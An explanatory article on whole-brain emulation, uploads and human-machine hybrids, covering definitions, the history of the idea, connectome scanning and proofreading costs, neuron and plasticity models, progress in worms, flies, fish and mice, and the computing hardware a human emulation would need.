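# Whole-brain emulation and human-machine hybrids: when they might arrive and what they would do to wealth and power

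## What emulations, uploads and human-machine hybrids are

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology in which a computer would run a model of a brain detailed enough to work as the brain does. A model that also preserves a particular person's memories and personality is an upload. A human-machine hybrid is a living person whose thinking depends in part on computers coupled to the brain. Nobody has built a working emulation of any animal, not even the worm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons, but people have written about the consequences for decades. Anyone who held a mind as software could copy it, whereas wages, elections and armies are all based on the assumption that each mind has its own body and takes about twenty years to grow.

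### Neurons, synapses and the connectome

A neuron is a nerve cell. Its branched projections, called dendrites, bring in signals from other neurons, and its axon carries signals away. One neuron signals to another at a junction called a synapse. At most synapses, a chemical called a neurotransmitter carries the signal across. A neuron that receives enough excitation fires, meaning it sends a brief electrical pulse down its axon. The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, and a single one often touches thousands of others, according to *Building Brains on a Computer*, a 2026 essay by Schons, the physician who led a 2025 review of the field.

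A connectome is a complete map of which neurons in a brain connect to which others. An emulation needs a connectome and much more. Electron microscopes have produced nearly all the existing maps, but they show the shapes of cells and very little of their chemistry, which determines how strong a synapse is and how readily a neuron fires. Hormones and other signalling substances also alter how neurons respond. A brain learns and remembers by changing its connections, a process called plasticity, so a model that froze every connection at the moment of the scan could form no lasting memory. Schons counts wiring, accurate neural activity, plasticity, and the influence of hormones and some non-neuronal cells as the minimum for an emulation, and finds no existing model that has them all.

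### What makes a model an emulation

The word comes from computing, where an emulator lets one machine run another's programs by reproducing the other machine's low-level functions. A simulation matches what a system does. An emulation also matches how the system does it, at some chosen level of detail. Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), in *Whole Brain Emulation*, put this in symbols. Let x(t) be the state of a brain at time t, I the input it receives and O its output:

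x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)) and O(t) = g(x(t))

Suppose a second system has state X and rules F and G. It simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts in a matching state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if, in addition, each state of one system corresponds to exactly one state of the other, and F is the same rule as f under that correspondence. The second system must then pass through the counterpart of every state that the brain passes through.

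Taken strictly, the definition is too demanding for any real brain. Even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until the copy no longer matches the original. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore suggest requiring only that the model's error stay below the noise already present in the brain. An upload that met this test would eventually diverge from what the original would have done, but still behave in a way the original could have.

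Emulating a brain at a "chosen level of detail" relies on the large assumption that anything finer can be left out or replaced with a simple rule. A program that emulates an old computer reproduces the contents of memory and the steps of the processor, but ignores the currents in the transistors because they make no difference to the logic. Nobody knows whether brains have a similar cut-off. It might lie at the synapse, where a simple rule for signal strength could replace the detailed chemistry. But if small-scale details affect larger-scale behaviour all the way down, as they do in a turbulent fluid, then whole-brain emulation is infeasible, as the 2008 roadmap acknowledges.

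Building an emulation does not require a theory of how the whole brain produces thought. Hanson (1994), in *If Uploads Come First*, compared the work to "porting" a program to a new machine, which a programmer who knows the language can do without understanding what the program does. Similarly, researchers with a good model of each small unit of the brain and a record of how the units connect could assemble a mind without understanding its higher organisation.

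*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between simulation and emulation with a language model trained on one person's diary. The model learns the text's statistical patterns and can imitate the writer's style and opinions well. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent something plausible, because the diary contains too little information to determine the state of the writer's brain. An emulation of the writer would retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

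A longer record does not obviously help. Sandberg and Bostrom compare a recording of a person's whole life, at under 2 × 10^14 bits, with a brain that has at least 10^14 synaptic strengths spread among 10^22 possible connections. Listing which connections exist would take roughly 3 × 10^15 bits if the wiring followed no pattern, more than ten times the size of the recording. Brains do have patterns, so the true figure is lower, but much of what a camera records is the person's surroundings rather than the person. A good imitation might still serve as well as an emulation for familiar tasks, but the two would probably behave differently in new circumstances.

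The threshold for a crude emulation is partly a matter of convention. Zanichelli and colleagues grade models on several scales, including wiring, cell types, plasticity and neuromodulation (the chemical signalling that adjusts how neurons behave). The most demanding grades require a complete connectome with verified synapses, connections that can grow and disappear, and several interacting chemical systems. The researchers call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons. A model that meets their minimum is only a candidate, because how faithfully it predicts the real brain's behaviour is measured separately.

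### A human brain in general, or one person's

"Emulating a human brain" can mean several different achievements. Sandberg and Bostrom separate them by what would count as success:

| Kind of emulation | What it must achieve |
|---|---|
| Species-generic | The full range of behaviour and learning typical of humans |
| Individual | Activity more like that of the original brain than of any other, with most of its memories and skills |
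| Social role-fit | Performance good enough to fill a particular job or social role |
| Mind | Subjective experience of the kind the original brain would have had |
| Personal identity | Survival of the original person, as the same person or as a true continuation |

An upload is an individual emulation. Someone who hopes to escape death by uploading also wants what the last row of the table describes, but measuring the model's behaviour could not settle whether they got it.

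Schons expects the first emulations to be "generic, rather than personality-preserving", because researchers will have to pool data from many brains to get enough. Most writing about wealth and power assumes uploads. In Hanson's essay, a contract lawyer makes a copy, and the copy can practise law at once. A generic emulation would have a human capacity to learn but no profession, and it is unclear what a mind built from pooled data would remember, if anything. Somebody would have to educate it, but only once, because the educated emulation and its skills could be copied as easily as an upload. The arguments about copying therefore still apply. The arguments about lineages (a lineage is all the copies that descend from one scanned person) fit less well, because a generic emulation doesn't come from a single person.

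### How the idea developed

Sandberg and Bostrom trace the idea to the British scientist J. D. Bernal, who in 1929 imagined people replacing their brain cells one at a time with synthetic parts. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, turned this into a step-by-step surgical procedure in *Dualism Through Reductionism* (Moravec, 1986). His book *Mind Children*, published in October 1988, brought his ideas to a wider public, and he drew the article *After Life* (Moravec, 1989) from it. In a 1989 technical report, the computer scientist Ralph Merkle described how electron microscopes and image-analysis software might map a human brain, and judged that a full map of its connections was a few decades away.

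Hanson, now an economist at George Mason University, asked in a 1994 essay what would follow if whole-brain emulation worked. Sandberg and Bostrom credit him with being the first to examine the economics of minds that can be copied. His scenario depends on the assumption that designing an intelligent machine from scratch would be harder than copying a brain, and that assumption has held up less well than the rest of the essay.

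The 2008 roadmap grew out of a workshop in Oxford in May 2007. It reduced the project to three capabilities: scanning a brain, turning the scan into a model, and running the model. The participants set aside social consequences, ethics and personal identity, and Zanichelli and colleagues did much the same in 2025. The engineering literature and the literature on consequences have therefore developed somewhat separately, and engineers may not be trying to build the obedient, employable, personality-preserving uploads that the economic scenarios assume.

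### Hybrids, and where a hybrid becomes an upload

The least invasive hybrids require no brain surgery. Moravec imagined a computer worn like eyeglasses that watches and listens for years, perhaps monitors its owner's brainwaves, and learns to anticipate every response. Hanson pictured "cyborg" workers whose ordinary brains are supplemented by software agents, visual pre-processors and private banks of information. Sensors outside the head measure the combined activity of many neurons and cannot distinguish single ones.

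A brain-computer interface is a device that reads signals from a brain, sends signals into it, or both. Some are worn, while implants with electrodes in the brain tissue can record individual cells, typically hundreds to a few thousand of them. Moravec imagined a far more ambitious version, in which a surgeon cuts the corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves of the brain, and connects the cut ends through an external computer. At first the computer only passes signals between the halves. It learns from those signals, then begins to add its own, and takes over lost functions as the brain ages.

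Gradual replacement is at the far end of the range. In Moravec's account, the patient stays awake while a robot surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons, writes a program that models the clump, and connects the program to the surrounding tissue. The patient holds a button that switches between the clump and the program. If pressing it makes no difference, the surgeon removes the clump and moves on to the next, until none are left.

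Once the last of the brain is gone, the result is an upload only if the software also reproduces the workings of the tissue it replaced. Clump-by-clump replacement meets both conditions, if it is possible. Moravec also proposed that the worn mimic could take over its owner's life after death, but on the definition above the mimic is a simulation, like the diary model but with better data. The computer between the hemispheres is harder to classify. It receives far richer signals than a diary provides, but it learns to predict the traffic between the hemispheres and may not do so by the same internal steps as the brain. Sandberg and Bostrom make a similar distinction, and would call it a transition to a "posthuman state", rather than emulation, if a person came to depend on external software until the brain no longer mattered.

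They also doubt that replacement would come first. The equipment would have to scan living, changing tissue and connect to it at a scale below a thousandth of a millimetre while the brain kept working. Anyone who had such equipment could instead use it to take apart and scan a preserved brain. A half-replaced brain would also gain little from its new half. In Moravec's account, the simulated clumps run slowly to stay in step with the remaining neurons, and the patient can turn up the speed only when the transfer is complete.

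### Copying, speed, backups and editing

Four properties of software minds carry most of the arguments about power, and Moravec named all of them in 1986.

Anyone with suitable hardware can copy an emulation. Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, notes that the copy begins as an adult with all the original's skills, and that the two diverge as their experiences differ. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, thought that a population of uploads might double in days or less, since no copy has to grow up. Each copy still needs a computer to run on.

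An emulation can also run faster than a brain. Moravec suggested a thousand times faster, which would fit nearly three years of thought into a day. But speed depends on the hardware, and an early emulation could just as well run slower.

An emulation can be saved and restored like any other file. If an accident destroys the running copy, its owner can start the last backup, which will lack any experiences since it was made. An experimenter can also return the emulation to an earlier saved state as often as they like.

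Editing is the least certain of the four, at least early on, because changing a memory or a motive in a chosen way requires understanding how the mind works. Copying, speeding up and saving a mind do not, which is why Hanson could liken uploading to porting software. Until researchers have that understanding, they could edit by trial and error. Hanson foresaw them using the software equivalent of psychoactive drugs, with repeated runs from an identical starting point. He did not recommend this, but expected that someone would try it if it worked.

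The biological part of a hybrid has none of these properties. The owner of an implant can copy, speed up, back up and rewrite its software, but the brain is still a single organ that works at its own pace and can't be restored after it dies. Drugs, surgery and training can alter the brain, but nobody can read out its state and write in another. How much this matters depends on how much of the useful thinking the brain does. Hanson assumed that the add-ons would do little without "that brain inside". If they could do most of the work alone, copying them would be very valuable, but the person would be contributing less and less.

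Hardly any of this depends on whether an emulation is conscious. An employer who hires a copied lawyer is paying for contracts, so an emulation at the social role-fit level is enough. Sandberg and Bostrom find that emulation up to that level needs no strong metaphysical assumptions. Hanson observes that an upload must act as if it has feelings, whether or not it does, because the original brain acted that way. The claim that no computer could reproduce even a brain's behaviour is a separate objection. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, competing uploads gradually hand over more of their mental functions to specialised modules, until the economy is rich and powerful but has no conscious beings left to enjoy it. The loss of consciousness would make that outcome a catastrophe, but it would not slow the competition. Beliefs about consciousness do matter, though, because they would affect who volunteers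 for scanning and whether legislators let a copy own property or vote.

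## Scanning a brain and building a working model from the scan

Every technique that can currently map a whole brain synapse by synapse works only on dead tissue. Technicians fix the brain with chemicals, cut it up and image it, and software traces each neuron through the images. Modellers then write an equation for every neuron and synapse, and use recordings from living animals to help set the numbers. Mapping has advanced much further than modelling. Researchers have finished connectomes, or complete wiring maps, of adult fruit flies, but nobody has built a model fly that can fly, court and learn.

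### Fixing, cutting and imaging

A scan starts at death, when technicians flush the brain with chemicals that hold its structure in place. The preserved tissue lasts, so in principle a person could arrange to have their brain preserved and then scanned later with better microscopes. The American company Nectome works on this kind of preservation. Nobody has established which molecules matter, so it is unclear whether current methods preserve everything an emulation would need.

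The technicians next stain the tissue with a heavy metal such as osmium, which makes cell membranes show up under an electron microscope. They then either cut the tissue into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre) and image each one, or image the face of a solid block, shave off a thin layer and repeat. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres wide, and the gap between the two sides of a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres, so connectome researchers want voxels (three-dimensional pixels) that are 10 to 20 nanometres on each side.

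The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 smaller ones that scan in parallel. Allowing for downtime and changes of sample, Zanichelli and colleagues put their real speed at 100 to 200 million voxels per second. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres contains 5 × 10^17 voxels at 10 nanometres, so twenty machines running day and night at the higher speed would take

5 × 10^17 ÷ (20 × 2 × 10^8 per second) = 1.25 × 10^8 seconds,

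or about four years. An advanced instrument costs between $500,000 and $10 million, and only a handful of facilities in the world own several.

X-rays could make much of the slicing unnecessary, because they can image tissue several millimetres thick at resolutions approaching 30 nanometres. But this generally requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator that research groups compete to use, and the detectors are not yet good enough for whole mammalian brains.

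### Expanding the tissue instead

Ordinary light microscopes are cheap, but they blur together features less than about 250 nanometres apart. Researchers using expansion microscopy get around this limit by enlarging the tissue. They embed a slice in a gel similar to the absorbent material in nappies, attach the tissue's molecules to the gel and add water. The gel swells and pulls the molecules apart evenly in all directions. After a 24-fold expansion, a standard microscope can pick out features that were originally about 15 nanometres across.

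Expanded tissue can also take fluorescent labels that stick to particular proteins, so the images show some of the chemistry that electron microscopes miss, such as which synapses excite and which inhibit. A 2025 method called LICONN does this in mouse tissue and also marks gap junctions, the direct electrical links between cells, which electron microscopes rarely reveal at scale. Zanichelli and colleagues report that tracing with LICONN is about as accurate as with the best electron microscopy.

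LICONN is slow. It took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, and at that rate one microscope would need about 370 years to image a mouse brain, compared with 80 for a 91-beam electron microscope. The LICONN team used a fairly inexpensive commercial microscope, so a laboratory could buy many of them, or prepare the tissue in the same way and use faster optics. Expanding large volumes of tissue without distorting them may be a harder problem.

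### Tracing and proofreading

After imaging, software aligns the images and identifies which voxels belong to which neuron. Google researchers did this for the male fruit fly connectome published in *Cell* in September 2026. They used a generative AI model to fill the small gaps where separately imaged blocks of tissue met. A second model then traced each neuron by filling in the space inside its membrane, according to IBTimes Australia's *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*.

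Even tiny error rates make this kind of tracing unreliable. An axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images spaced 20 nanometres apart. If the software lost track of the axon in one image in 100,000, and the errors were independent, it would have about a 61% chance (0.99999^50,000) of following the axon from end to end. Human proofreaders have to find and correct errors that split one neuron into several or merge two into one.

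The fly team spent 44 person-years on proofreading, according to RedState's *Scientists Map the Male Fruit Fly Brain* (2026), which takes the figure from the *Cell* paper. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is about half an hour for each of the 166,700 neurons, close to the 20 to 30 minutes that Schons gives for a fly neuron. A large mouse neuron can take 40 hours. If all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain took that long, proofreading them would take 1.4 million person-years. Many are simpler, but the work would still require far more people than any project could plausibly employ.

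Google's PATHFINDER, released in 2025, automates much of this work. It proposes many ways to join the fragments of a neuron, then uses a second network to check whether each result has a plausible shape. That network was trained on thousands of human-checked reconstructions, so it can reject a join that would give a neuron an impossible branch. Its developers report that it lets people proofread up to 84 times as much tissue per hour of work. They tested it on axons in one unusually clean set of mouse images, and Zanichelli and colleagues caution that other researchers still have to show the same gain on different data.

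Other tools have produced smaller gains. *Autoproof* (Huang, Katz and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia on decisions that proofreaders had made on the male fly. The paper estimates that the model could deliver 90% of the value of one proofreading procedure at 80% less cost. The same system attached 200,000 loose fragments to neurons, which would have taken a person four years, but this raised the share of connections in the finished map by only 1.3 percentage points. *Probe-EM* (2026) introduces a method that cuts manual proofreading time by a third. All these tools reduce the human work without eliminating it, and the last few per cent of connections take a lot of work to recover.

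Protein barcodes make neurons easier to tell apart. Researchers use viruses to deliver genes for a set of marker proteins, and each neuron makes its own random combination. Antibodies then colour the proteins. If a slice is lost or torn, software can match the two ends of a broken axon by their colours. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is developing the technique for whole mouse brains.

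Twenty-five markers, each either present or absent, give 2^25 possible barcodes, or about 34 million. A human brain has more than 80 billion neurons, so roughly 2,400 of them would share each barcode. A mix-up is likely only where two neurons with the same barcode touch. Zanichelli and colleagues calculate that about 10 million neurons in a human brain would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, a rate they consider good compared with the tracing errors of electron microscopy.

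Getting the barcode genes into brain cells is a bigger obstacle. One of the better viruses reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells when injected into the blood. The cells also have to be alive to make the proteins, so barcodes could not help with a brain that had already been preserved. A person who hoped to become an upload would need gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

### The price of a mouse and the price of a human

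The first worm connectome cost about $16,500 per neuron in today's money, or roughly $5 million for the whole animal. Recent projects on small animals have cut this to around $100 per neuron. Mammalian neurons cost more because they are larger and more branched. Schons estimates that proofreading alone costs about $1,000 per rodent neuron, although Zanichelli and colleagues estimate the direct labour at closer to $400.

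In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a complete mouse connectome would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading, and could take 17 years. Zanichelli and colleagues cite a lower minimum for proofreading, "upwards of $1 billion". Schons now thinks $100 million and five years could be enough for the project.

Most of the difference comes from proofreading. Dividing Wellcome's proofreading estimate of $7–21 billion by PATHFINDER's factor of 84 leaves $83–250 million. Adding imaging at Wellcome's price would bring the total to about $280–550 million, so reaching $100 million also requires cheaper imaging, which Schons expects from expansion microscopy, and further help from barcodes. Later in the same essay, he estimates that the first mouse would cost in the "low hundreds of millions" and each one after that tens of millions, so the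 $100 million figure is best treated as the optimistic end. A US National Institutes of Health programme aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028, which should provide an actual cost to compare with these estimates.

Schons estimates the cost of a human connectome by multiplying the mouse cost by a round 1,000. This gives about $100 billion for the first one and tens of billions for later ones, assuming current microscope and storage prices and almost fully automated proofreading. But imaging costs depend on volume, and a human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, though only about 1,200 times as many neurons. Multiplying Wellcome's mouse imaging estimate by 2,400 gives $480–720 billion for imaging alone, so $100 billion would be too little at today's electron microscopy prices.

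Other reasonable assumptions lower the figure just as much. Doubling the voxel size from 10 to 20 nanometres cuts the number of voxels by a factor of eight, from 1.2 × 10^21 to 1.5 × 10^20. Later scans would also reuse the microscopes bought for the first. If a later scan cost $30 billion at 10 nanometres, and costs fell in proportion to the number of voxels, a scan at 20 nanometres would cost a little under $4 billion, or less than five cents per neuron. Estimates of $4 billion and $100 billion can therefore describe much the same technology, with different assumptions about how much detail an emulation needs, whether the price includes building the facility, and how far equipment prices will fall. Schons budgets only tens of billions of dollars for the first complete human emulation, less than his figure for the scan alone, which makes sense only if he expects prices to drop before anyone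 starts.

The images would also need a lot of storage. At a resolution of 10 nanometres, those of a whole human brain would take up 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes), while the world's total storage in 2025 was about 16 zettabytes. Compression can already shrink such images 128-fold without harming the tracing, which would bring the total down to around 20 exabytes (20 million terabytes). That is still a lot for one project, but storage looks like a smaller obstacle than microscopes.

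### From a wiring diagram to equations

Running a connectome requires a rule for what each neuron does with its inputs. One of the simplest is the leaky integrate-and-fire model, which treats the neuron as a container that fills with charge and slowly leaks:

τ du/dt = −(u − u_rest) + R·I(t)

Here u is the voltage across the cell's membrane, u_rest the voltage it settles at when nothing arrives, I(t) the incoming current, R the membrane's resistance and τ the time the charge takes to leak away. When u reaches a threshold, the model neuron fires and u drops back to a reset value. The current comes from other neurons:

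I_i(t) = Σ_j w_ij s_j(t)

where s_j(t) is the pulse that follows each firing of neuron j, and w_ij is the strength of the connection from j to i. A connectome shows which of the w_ij are not zero. It does not directly give their values, or τ, or the threshold.

More detailed equations have more unknowns. The Hodgkin–Huxley model tracks sodium and potassium currents separately and reproduces the shape of each electrical pulse. Modellers can also divide a neuron into compartments to represent the processing in its branches. Two to five compartments may be enough in many situations, but some models use thousands. Schons counts between 100 and 10,000 adjustable parameters in even a simple model neuron.

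Researchers can infer some of those numbers from the scan. In 2021, Holler and colleagues measured the strength of synapses in slices of mouse cortex, then examined the same tissue under an electron microscope and found that bigger synapses were reliably stronger. Labels used in expansion microscopy could also show the type and number of receptors. If enough such relationships between structure and function hold, a scan could provide most of what a model needs.

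For the rest, modellers fit the equations to recordings. They run the model, compare its activity with that of the real neurons, and adjust the numbers in the equations to reduce the difference, much as engineers train an artificial neural network. But many different sets of numbers can produce the same activity. If two neurons always fire together, one may be exciting the other or a third may be driving both, and recordings alone can't show which. An experimenter has to switch one on and see what the other does. Optogenetics, in which researchers give neurons light-sensitive channels and control them with a laser, makes this possible for single cells. Zanichelli and colleagues want such experiments across whole small nervous systems, and expect them to determine a model's numbers with far less data than passive recording would need.

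### The limits of recording

No one has recorded more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once with single-cell detail. Electrodes detect every pulse from each neuron within reach, but they usually sample about a thousand neurons, and inserting each electrode damages tissue. Optical methods cover many more neurons. Researchers engineer the neurons to produce a protein that glows when calcium enters the cell, which happens when the neuron fires, and then film the glow. They have recorded about a million neurons at once in the mouse cortex this way, but the glow changes slowly, so separate pulses often blur together.

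These records fall far short of covering a whole brain. Sampling a million neurons 20 times a second produces 20 million measurements per second. Sampling all 70 million neurons in a mouse brain 200 times a second would produce 14 billion, 700 times as many, and a human brain would produce over 17 trillion at the same rate. Better cameras will not be enough, because tissue scatters light and microscopes cannot pick out single cells deeper than about 1.5 millimetres. Many chemical signals are even harder to follow, because sensors exist for only some 12 to 15 of the hundreds of substances that modulate neurons.

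Zanichelli and colleagues conclude that recording activity across a whole mammalian brain will remain infeasible for the foreseeable future, while mapping its structure will keep getting easier because researchers can spend years imaging dead tissue. Anyone who wants to emulate a mouse or a human will therefore have to predict activity from structure. The plan is to learn how the two are related in worms, fish and flies, where researchers can measure both, and then apply the result to larger brains. Schons calls this approach speculative and surprisingly neglected. Human emulation depends on this step more than any other, and cheaper scans do not make it more likely to work.

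### Why a snapshot cannot learn

Even if the scan and the fitting both succeeded and every synaptic strength w_ij were right, an emulation with those strengths fixed could not form lasting memories. New experiences would change its voltages and firing patterns, but once that activity died down, the network would be exactly as it was before. Real synapses also weaken or strengthen briefly with use, and a model can include this, but the effects fade within seconds.

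Modellers therefore need a rule for how each w changes. A common one is spike-timing-dependent plasticity. Let Δt be the time from the firing of the sending neuron to the firing of the receiving one:

Δw = A₊ e^(−Δt/τ₊) if Δt > 0, and Δw = −A₋ e^(Δt/τ₋) if Δt < 0

The connection strengthens if the sender fires just before the receiver and weakens if it fires just after. The constants A₊ and A₋ set how large the changes are, and τ₊ and τ₋ set how close together the two pulses must be. This rule doesn't match how real synapses behave when neurons fire rapidly or in bursts, so more elaborate versions track several pulses or the calcium flowing into the cell. Brains also grow new connections and remove old ones over days or weeks, which no formula for the strength of an existing synapse can describe.

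A scan of a dead brain can't supply these constants. It might show that a synapse is large, but not whether it has been that size for ten years or doubled last week. To find the rule, an experimenter needs the strength of the same synapse before and after a change, and a record of what both neurons did in between, but the brain can be scanned only once. Scanning one trained animal and one untrained animal is a poor substitute, because their brains would have differed anyway. A related problem affects "digital twins", models that keep updating to match a living person. Electron microscopy is poorly suited to following a brain that keeps changing, according to a review led by Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*.

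If all synapses of a given type follow the same rule for changing strength, researchers might be able to measure that rule in animals or in slices of living human tissue, and take only the current strengths from the person's own scan. This would fail if the rule depended on molecules that the scan did not record, or varied too much between people. Long-term plasticity is hard to study because the changes take hours or days and involve long chains of chemical reactions. An upload with the wrong rule might seem perfect in its first hour and then learn badly, or lose old memories as new activity overwrote them. A brief test after start-up would not reveal the fault, but an employer who hoped to keep copies working for months would soon notice it.

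### Worms, fish, flies and mice

The table shows how much data modellers have to work with.

| Animal | Wiring at synaptic resolution | Largest recordings of single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About ten complete connectomes | About half the neurons, in a worm held still |
| Larval zebrafish | Whole brains imaged, proofreading under way | About 80% of the brain |
| Fruit fly | Complete male brain and nerve cord, complete female brain | Tens of thousands of neurons |
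| Mouse | One cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly not proofread | About a million neurons, around 1% of the brain |
| Human | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly not proofread | Small samples from patients |

Sceptics often point to the worm C. elegans. Its wiring diagram dates from 1986, and computers of that era could have simulated 300 simple neurons, yet there is still no emulation. Schons replies that researchers lack the data. A crawling worm twists into loops and swings its head by nearly twice the head's width every second, which makes recording so difficult that researchers have captured the activity of less than a third of its neurons during free movement. One analysis found that highly predictive models would need almost ten times as many recordings as exist. Models that link the connectome to a simulated body reproduce some basic behaviours. Forty years of work on the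 worm is good evidence that a connectome alone is not enough, but it doesn't show what a connectome combined with much better recordings could achieve.

The zebrafish larva is small and transparent, which makes it the best candidate for getting both activity recordings and a wiring map from the same animal. Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded over 70,000 neurons in one larva as it responded to a series of tasks, then scanned its brain with an electron microscope. The project has cost more than $10 million since 2019. The recordings form the basis of ZAPBench, a 2025 benchmark in which a model uses 10 seconds of activity to predict the next 30 and is scored on its average error per neuron. The recordings contain only one measurement per second, so the benchmark can't test predictions of individual pulses, and a purely statistical forecaster could do well without resembling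 a brain. The more interesting experiment will be to check whether knowing the wiring improves the predictions, once the connectome is ready. Schons expected the map in 2026, but in September Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* still listed larval zebrafish among the next brains to be mapped.

Models of the fly brain have gone furthest using wiring alone. In 2024 a group at the University of California, Berkeley, built a model from the female fly's connectome that included all 140,000 neurons, their connections and whether each connection excites or inhibits. The researchers simulated sugar signals in the taste neurons and tracked how activity spread. The firing matched recordings from real flies reasonably well, and the model reproduced aspects of feeding and grooming, which is impressive for a model based on little more than a wiring map. But most of the simulated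 neurons did not fire during the feeding test, and the model did not learn. Success with a short, largely inborn reflex is weak evidence about behaviour that depends on memory or mood.

The male map added the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord, so modellers can now trace a path from the senses through the brain to the neurons that drive the muscles. About 95% of the brain's cells have counterparts in both sexes, which should help anyone who wants to combine data from several animals into a generic emulation. Within days of publication, hobbyists had connected a simulation of the male fly's network to video games. One of them, Alex Wormuth, turned the brightness and colours of the game *DOOM* into signals for particular visual neurons and used the activity of other neurons to move, turn and shoot. IlSoftware.it's *La mappa del cervello di una mosca ora fa girare DOOM* points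 out that the developers chose which cells controlled which commands. If programmers design the link between neurons and movement in any brain model with a virtual body, convincing behaviour may owe more to their design than to the brain. A good control would be to scramble the wiring and check whether the behaviour breaks down.

Models of rodent brains cover only parts of the brain, and their methods trade realism for accuracy in different ways. The Blue Brain Project in Switzerland modelled 4.2 million neurons of rat cortex in great detail. Its researchers had no connectome, so they assumed that neurons whose branches passed close together could connect, then removed connections until the density looked right. The model's activity resembled a living animal's, but other wiring might have produced the same result. The Allen Institute in Seattle built a smaller model of mouse visual cortex,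 with about 52,000 detailed neurons, and tuned it to match recordings of mice watching moving stripes. Independent experiments confirmed some of its predictions about the wiring. A later study found that the model got the pattern of electrical currents wrong, and improved the model by adjusting the connection strengths and adding feedback from other areas.

In 2025, Wang and colleagues trained an artificial neural network on 900 minutes of neural recordings from mice watching films, without using data on the brain's wiring (Zanichelli and colleagues also review this work). The network learned to predict how individual neurons would respond to new films. A core trained on eight mice worked for other mice after the researchers retrained only the input and output stages, and it predicted responses more accurately than networks trained from scratch on each mouse. By the previous section's definition,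 this is a simulation. A good simulation may be all that a neuroscientist or a company needs for many purposes, and it may well arrive sooner than an emulation.

Projects to model the human brain are following the same route. Stanford University plans to build a "digital twin" of the human brain and train it on data that its scientists will collect over five years. The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports questions about the project's feasibility and usefulness. Zhang's review also predicts that human twins will combine detailed maps of a few small regions with statistical estimates and whole-brain MRI. A team at Fudan University in Shanghai has already simulated 86 billion neurons, but it had to extrapolate their wiring from an MRI scan far too coarse to show individual cells.

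## What it takes to run an emulation: hardware, speed and cost

A computer runs a brain model in small time steps, often a tenth of a millisecond each. At every step it calculates the new state of each neuron and synapse and delivers any pulses that are due. The hardware needs enough memory to hold the whole network, links fast enough to move the data, and enough processing power for the arithmetic, which is probably the easiest of the three requirements to meet for a model the size of a human brain.

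### How the detail of the model sets the arithmetic

Simulating a leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the simplest kind in the previous section, takes 4 to 40 arithmetic operations per millisecond of brain time, according to Zanichelli and colleagues. A Hodgkin–Huxley neuron takes anywhere from a few hundred to well over a thousand, and splitting it into compartments multiplies that number. For 86 billion neurons, the least demanding integrate-and-fire version needs about 3 × 10^14 operations per second and a five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley version about 3 × 10^17, not counting synapses. Nobody knows how much detail is enough, which is why Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates for a human brain ranged from 10^15 to 10^30 operations per second.

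Zanichelli and colleagues use two reference scenarios. The simpler one has integrate-and-fire neurons, and synapses whose effect rises and fades along a fixed curve. The more detailed one has five-compartment Hodgkin–Huxley neurons, and synapses that weaken with use and recover over the following seconds. Neither includes long-term plasticity or neuromodulation.

They show the totals only on a chart. A precise figure for the detailed scenario, 1.4 × 10^19 operations per second, appears in *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?*, a 2026 memo on the online forum LessWrong. Its author wrote it with the help of an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, which drafted most of the appendices, including the one with the hardware calculations. The author calls the results rough, and they need checking before anyone relies on them. This one holds up, given the unit costs that the memo takes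 from the data published with the 2025 report:

neurons: 8.6 × 10^10 × 3.45 × 10^6 = 3.0 × 10^17

synapses: 1.7 × 10^14 × 8.0 × 10^4 = 1.36 × 10^19

The sum is 1.39 × 10^19, close to Schons's round figure of 10^19. Synapses account for 98% of it, because there are about 2,000 for every neuron and the program updates each one 10,000 times a second. Zanichelli and colleagues cite estimates of 100 to 1,000 trillion synapses for the whole brain, and the top of that range would raise the total to about 8 × 10^19.

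### Why memory and communication are tighter limits

AI hardware is usually measured against the Nvidia H100 chip, and an H100-equivalent is any amount of hardware that matches one H100. The chip has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, which it can read at about 3 terabytes per second, and it performs 67 trillion general-purpose operations per second. Its advertised peak is far higher, but that figure applies to circuits built for multiplying dense blocks of numbers. An emulation can't use those circuits because brain wiring is too sparse and irregular. Zanichelli and colleagues compare the human scenario with xAI's Colossus cluster, whose first 100,000 H100s had a theoretical peak of 10^20 operations per second, seven times what the detailed scenario needs. Counting only general-purpose arithmetic, the same cluster performs 6.7 × 10^18 operations per second, about half of what that scenario needs.

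Moving the data is much worse. Each synapse in the detailed scenario needs about 16 bytes of memory, and a program that updates all of them at every step has to read

1.7 × 10^14 × 16 bytes × 10,000 per second = 2.7 × 10^19 bytes per second.

That would take 9 million H100s, most of them idle while waiting for data. Reusing data already on the chip might cut this tenfold, which would still leave 900,000.

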